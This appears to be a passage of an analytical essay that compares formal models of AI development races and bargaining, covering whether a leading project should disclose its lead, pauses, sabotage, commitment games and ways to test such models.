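Conflict is possible whether parties are completely unable to make binding commitments or fully able to. Powell's states fight because they lack this ability, but it may lead DiGiovanni's AI systems into conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk also thinks this ability could either help AI systems cooperate or make conflict worse.

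The models also have similar gaps. Each actor behaves like a single person, only one thing is at stake, and nobody outside the contest can join it. Van Beek, Lopate and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hierarchy and war* that formal models of war are "typically dyadic", meaning they have two actors.

### Whether a leader should reveal its lead

The models give different answers about whether a leading project should reveal how far ahead it is, because they differ in how a rival can respond. Depending on the model, the rival might cut its safety precautions, slow down, attack or demand more.

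In the 2013 race model, public information is more dangerous than private information in most cases when the danger is averaged over all possible leads, but its effect in a particular race depends on the size of the lead. Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 2. A leader with a capability of 1.4 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.93. If both capabilities become public and the rival's is 0.8, the leader chooses complete safety (1). If the rival's is 1.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2. A leader would therefore prefer to publish a large lead and hide a small one. But if every leader did this, rivals would take silence as a sign that the race was close.

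This answer assumes that the slightest lead decides the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome, public information became the safer kind unless a small lead still made winning very likely.

In the race-or-pause model, proof of who is ahead has mixed effects. Suppose the winner takes everything and two governments wrongly think they are level. If they put the harm from a catastrophe at 4, they might both pause or both race, but proof that one was ahead by 0.2 would lead both to pause. If they put the harm at 2, then with the same proof, the leader would pause and the follower would race. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 6 per cent, compared with zero if both had paused and 15 per cent if both had raced. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead makes a moratorium easier, but they leave this for future work.

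In the pacing model, secrecy is harmful because restraint can depend on a rival noticing a breach and responding. The rival therefore needs to see whether a company is keeping to the safe pace. Seeing the size of the company's lead may not help, because a leader that is far enough ahead would rather keep racing. A follower that learned of such a lead would expect no pause, whereas in the 2013 race model a large lead is reassuring.

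Better information can also undermine restraint when companies distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each company thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If the unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year.

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, two willing companies can both stop at the start.
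- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, neither stops, because each would rather race until it hears that the other has stopped.
- If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

Gan considers a more radical form of disclosure, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its research adds, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Disclosing safety work to auditors has a much smaller effect in this model, because companies still gain just as much from moving fast. Even if every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of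 catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

A rival that can attack may also use information about the leader's progress to decide whether to do so. In the sabotage example, attacking reduces the rival's payoff by 25 on average and a successful bid for dominance by the leader would reduce it by 100, so the rival attacks if it thinks the bid has more than a 25 per cent chance of success. A leader with a 60 per cent chance is safer if its rival believes the chance is 20 per cent, while a leader with a 10 per cent chance is safer if it can prove this to a rival that fears it is 30 per cent. Deterrence therefore needs observation, but observation can also provoke an attack. A leader is safer proving that it is not doing the most threatening kind of research than advertising its lead.

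When AI systems can make binding commitments, a system that reads another's program may end up worse off, because the other can demand more from anyone who has read it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that being able to verify each other's decision procedures has both benefits and drawbacks for bargaining.

A lead matters to such systems partly because it improves their outside options. In the data-centre example, the talks failed because company A could not prove that its outside option was 7. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can bind themselves to reveal private information only under certain conditions. With such a commitment, A would open its records only if B had already bound itself to split the surplus equally. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under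 some assumptions, such agents can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator.

Companies may also announce progress to influence their competitors. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons for doing this that economists have found in patent races, such as signalling strength and driving out risk-averse competitors. A rival that learns it is behind will not necessarily become reckless. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), if the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology before catching up.

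### Parts that a mechanistic model needs

*Models, Conceptual and Predictive* (Dowding and Lenine, 2021) adopts the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a mechanism, in which each part follows a stable rule and can change independently of the others. A new part is worth adding to a model of AI bargaining only if it changes a conclusion that someone might act on. At least seven parts meet this condition.

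**Concrete capabilities.** The race-or-pause model combines computing power, research progress and national income into a single capability gap. Suppose capability is software efficiency multiplied by chips, and one state has four times its rival's efficiency while the rival has four times as many chips. The two are level, but a pause could still favour one of them if it stops research while chip production continues. If the first state's stock of chips grows by half during the pause and the second's doubles, the second ends the pause ahead by 8 to 6, which gives the first a reason to refuse to pause.

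**Separate interests of companies, governments and leaders.** When two level states both put the cost of catastrophe at 4, a mutual pause is stable. If one president ignores three-quarters of that cost because it would probably fall after the president's term ends, that president acts as if the cost were 1 and races, and the other state then does better by racing too. Companies may also disagree with their governments. In the pacing example, both companies prefer to race when the hazard is 3 per cent a year, a level of risk that a government might find unacceptable.

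**Third parties and coalitions.** Companies A and B had outside options of 3 and 1 and split their 10 into 6 for A and 4 for B. If a third company, C, could replace B and also had an outside option of 1, B and C would bid against each other until A got 9, and B's share would fall from 4 to 1 even though nothing about B had changed.

Van Beek and colleagues simulate many states that can join a group led by a major power. Members give up some independence in return for security and better information about their opponents. Most of the simulated wars are between members of different groups, as in the historical record. Hostile states in the simulation tend to join different groups in the first place, so the groups change where wars happen without making them more frequent. A model of two states might instead suggest that rival groups make their members hostile. If AI alliances worked like the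 simulated groups, breaking them up would not necessarily make war less likely. Outsiders can also matter just by watching, and DiGiovanni includes their presence among the things an AI system's bargaining program might take into account.

**Linked issues.** Suppose a pause in AI development would be worth 4 to one state and −1 to another. The second state would refuse it. But if the first state adds a trade concession that costs it 2 and is worth 3 to the second, both gain 2 from the package. Linking the two issues also means that a quarrel over trade could end the pause.

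**Attitudes to risk.** In the earlier example of bargaining between AI systems, Bob didn't read Alice's program because he preferred a 70 per cent chance of 50 to a certain 30. If he dislikes risk enough to value each amount at its square root, the certain 30 is worth 5.5 to him and the gamble only 4.9, so he reads the program and the conflict disappears. Malone and Spaniel (2021) find a similar effect between states in *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War*. Uncertainty about how much an opponent values the prize can lead a risk-averse state to make a safer offer, so such uncertainty does not always make war more likely.

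**Timing.** In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when development stops. A company whose rival stands still should stop once the yearly hazard exceeds the yearly rate at which continued development raises profits. Fudenberg and Koh also consider danger that persists after development stops. In that case, the company should stop once profit growth is no greater than the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. Suppose development raises profits by 10 per cent a year, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and the hazard rises by two percentage points a year. The company should stop once the hazard exceeds 10 per cent in the main model, but at any hazard up to 15 per cent if the danger persists.

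| Hazard now | If the danger ends with development | If the danger persists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | Carry on | Stop |
| 35% a year | Stop | Carry on |

When the danger persists, a company facing a 35 per cent hazard expects so little future that a further increase in the hazard hardly matters to it. A high estimate of the risk might therefore stop a company in one model and encourage it to continue in the other.

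**How perceptions of strength form.** In the earlier example from the 2013 race model with public information, the leader was ahead by 0.4 and chose a safety level of 0.8. If a misleading demonstration by its rival convinces the leader that it is ahead by only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent, although neither team's capability has changed. The rival is worse off too, but might still exaggerate its capability to impress investors.

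### The case for simple models

If each of these seven parts had only three settings, the model would have 2,187 versions (3⁷). Nobody has observed a completed race to superintelligence that could show which version is right. With so many choices, a modeller could probably find a version to support almost any policy.

Gan's model already needs 16 inputs, and some combinations of them don't work. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would make companies choose the research share that Gan assumes they choose when racing. Roussel and colleagues list several extensions to their model, but warn that added complexity can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. Van Beek and colleagues left geography and domestic politics out of their model for similar reasons.

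Powell described such models in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) as too spare to explain particular outcomes.

The political theorist James Johnson compares formal models to Aesop's fables. As Dowding and Lenine describe this view, a model teaches a lesson but makes no predictions, cannot be tested and is neither true nor false. The lesson of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, is that people may fail to cooperate even when they would all benefit. When subjects in experiments cooperated more than expected, game theorists replied that the subjects might have had different preferences or been playing a different game.

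Johnson's main example is research on majority voting. Suppose three governments vote on how to divide 10 units. A split of 5, 5 and 0 loses to 6, 0 and 4, because the first and third governments each get more. That split then loses to 0, 5 and 5, and the voting could continue indefinitely. Later researchers showed how rules about who may propose what can stop the cycle. Johnson concludes from this that small changes in rules can have large effects.

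Dowding and Lenine reply that a model must make predictions if it is to explain anything, but they distinguish these from forecasts. A scientific prediction is conditional, meaning that a certain type of result should follow if certain conditions hold. Plate tectonics explains how earthquakes arise without forecasting the date of the next one. The prisoner's dilemma predicts a poor joint result wherever people have the preferences and choices it describes. Dowding and Lenine accept that part of their disagreement with Johnson is only about words, since he would call the same statement a moral.

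"Openness makes races more dangerous" and "secrecy makes restraint harder" are both reasonable lessons about disclosure, and each can warn a company about a danger it has overlooked. But they imply opposite advice. To decide which one applies, the company has to know whether its rival can respond, how decisive a small lead would be, and whether anyone might attack.

An adviser can compromise on complexity by starting with a simple model, adding one part at a time and keeping a part only if it changes the advice. Most of the seven parts might be unnecessary for a question about two friendly companies sharing safety research, while a question about a treaty between the United States and China could need all of them.

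### Ways to check a model

A correct prediction is weak evidence for a model, because other mechanisms could have produced the same outcome. Most of the models above, for example, can explain why two companies race. Dowding and Lenine mention process tracing, in which researchers look for evidence of each step between cause and result. For the 2013 race, they could check company records for cases where managers learned that a rival was close and then shortened safety tests. If managers had shortened the tests before they heard about the rival, the model's explanation would be wrong even if its prediction was right.

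Experiments can test individual parts of these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people respond to a rival's unsafe choices. An experimenter who also asked players how they valued each possible result could tell whether a surprising choice contradicted the theory or just reflected preferences different from those the model assumes.

A model is also more convincing if it reproduces patterns that nobody built into it. The simulation by van Beek and colleagues reproduces a statistical pattern in how often conflicts begin, which researchers first noticed about 80 years ago and few theories had tried to explain. There is no comparable record of AI races yet against which to test models.

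Role-playing games can reveal what a model leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a game that gives players wide freedom to explore possible AI futures. If players repeatedly made a move that a model did not allow, such as forming a coalition, the modeller would have a reason to add it. The games cannot show how likely an outcome is, and the people who ran them still swung between optimism and pessimism about the future.

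The strongest test would be to write down conditional predictions before an event. Gan has already made one, that the White House Accord will not slow the race. Auditors could test this by recording the share of computing power each company devotes to capability research. A fall in that share would count against the model unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, could explain it.

A rule requiring companies to report their internal progress to one another would allow a more direct comparison of the models. If two companies learned that they were almost level, the 2013 race model predicts that they would do less safety testing. The pacing model predicts that both could then slow down, if the hazard was high enough.
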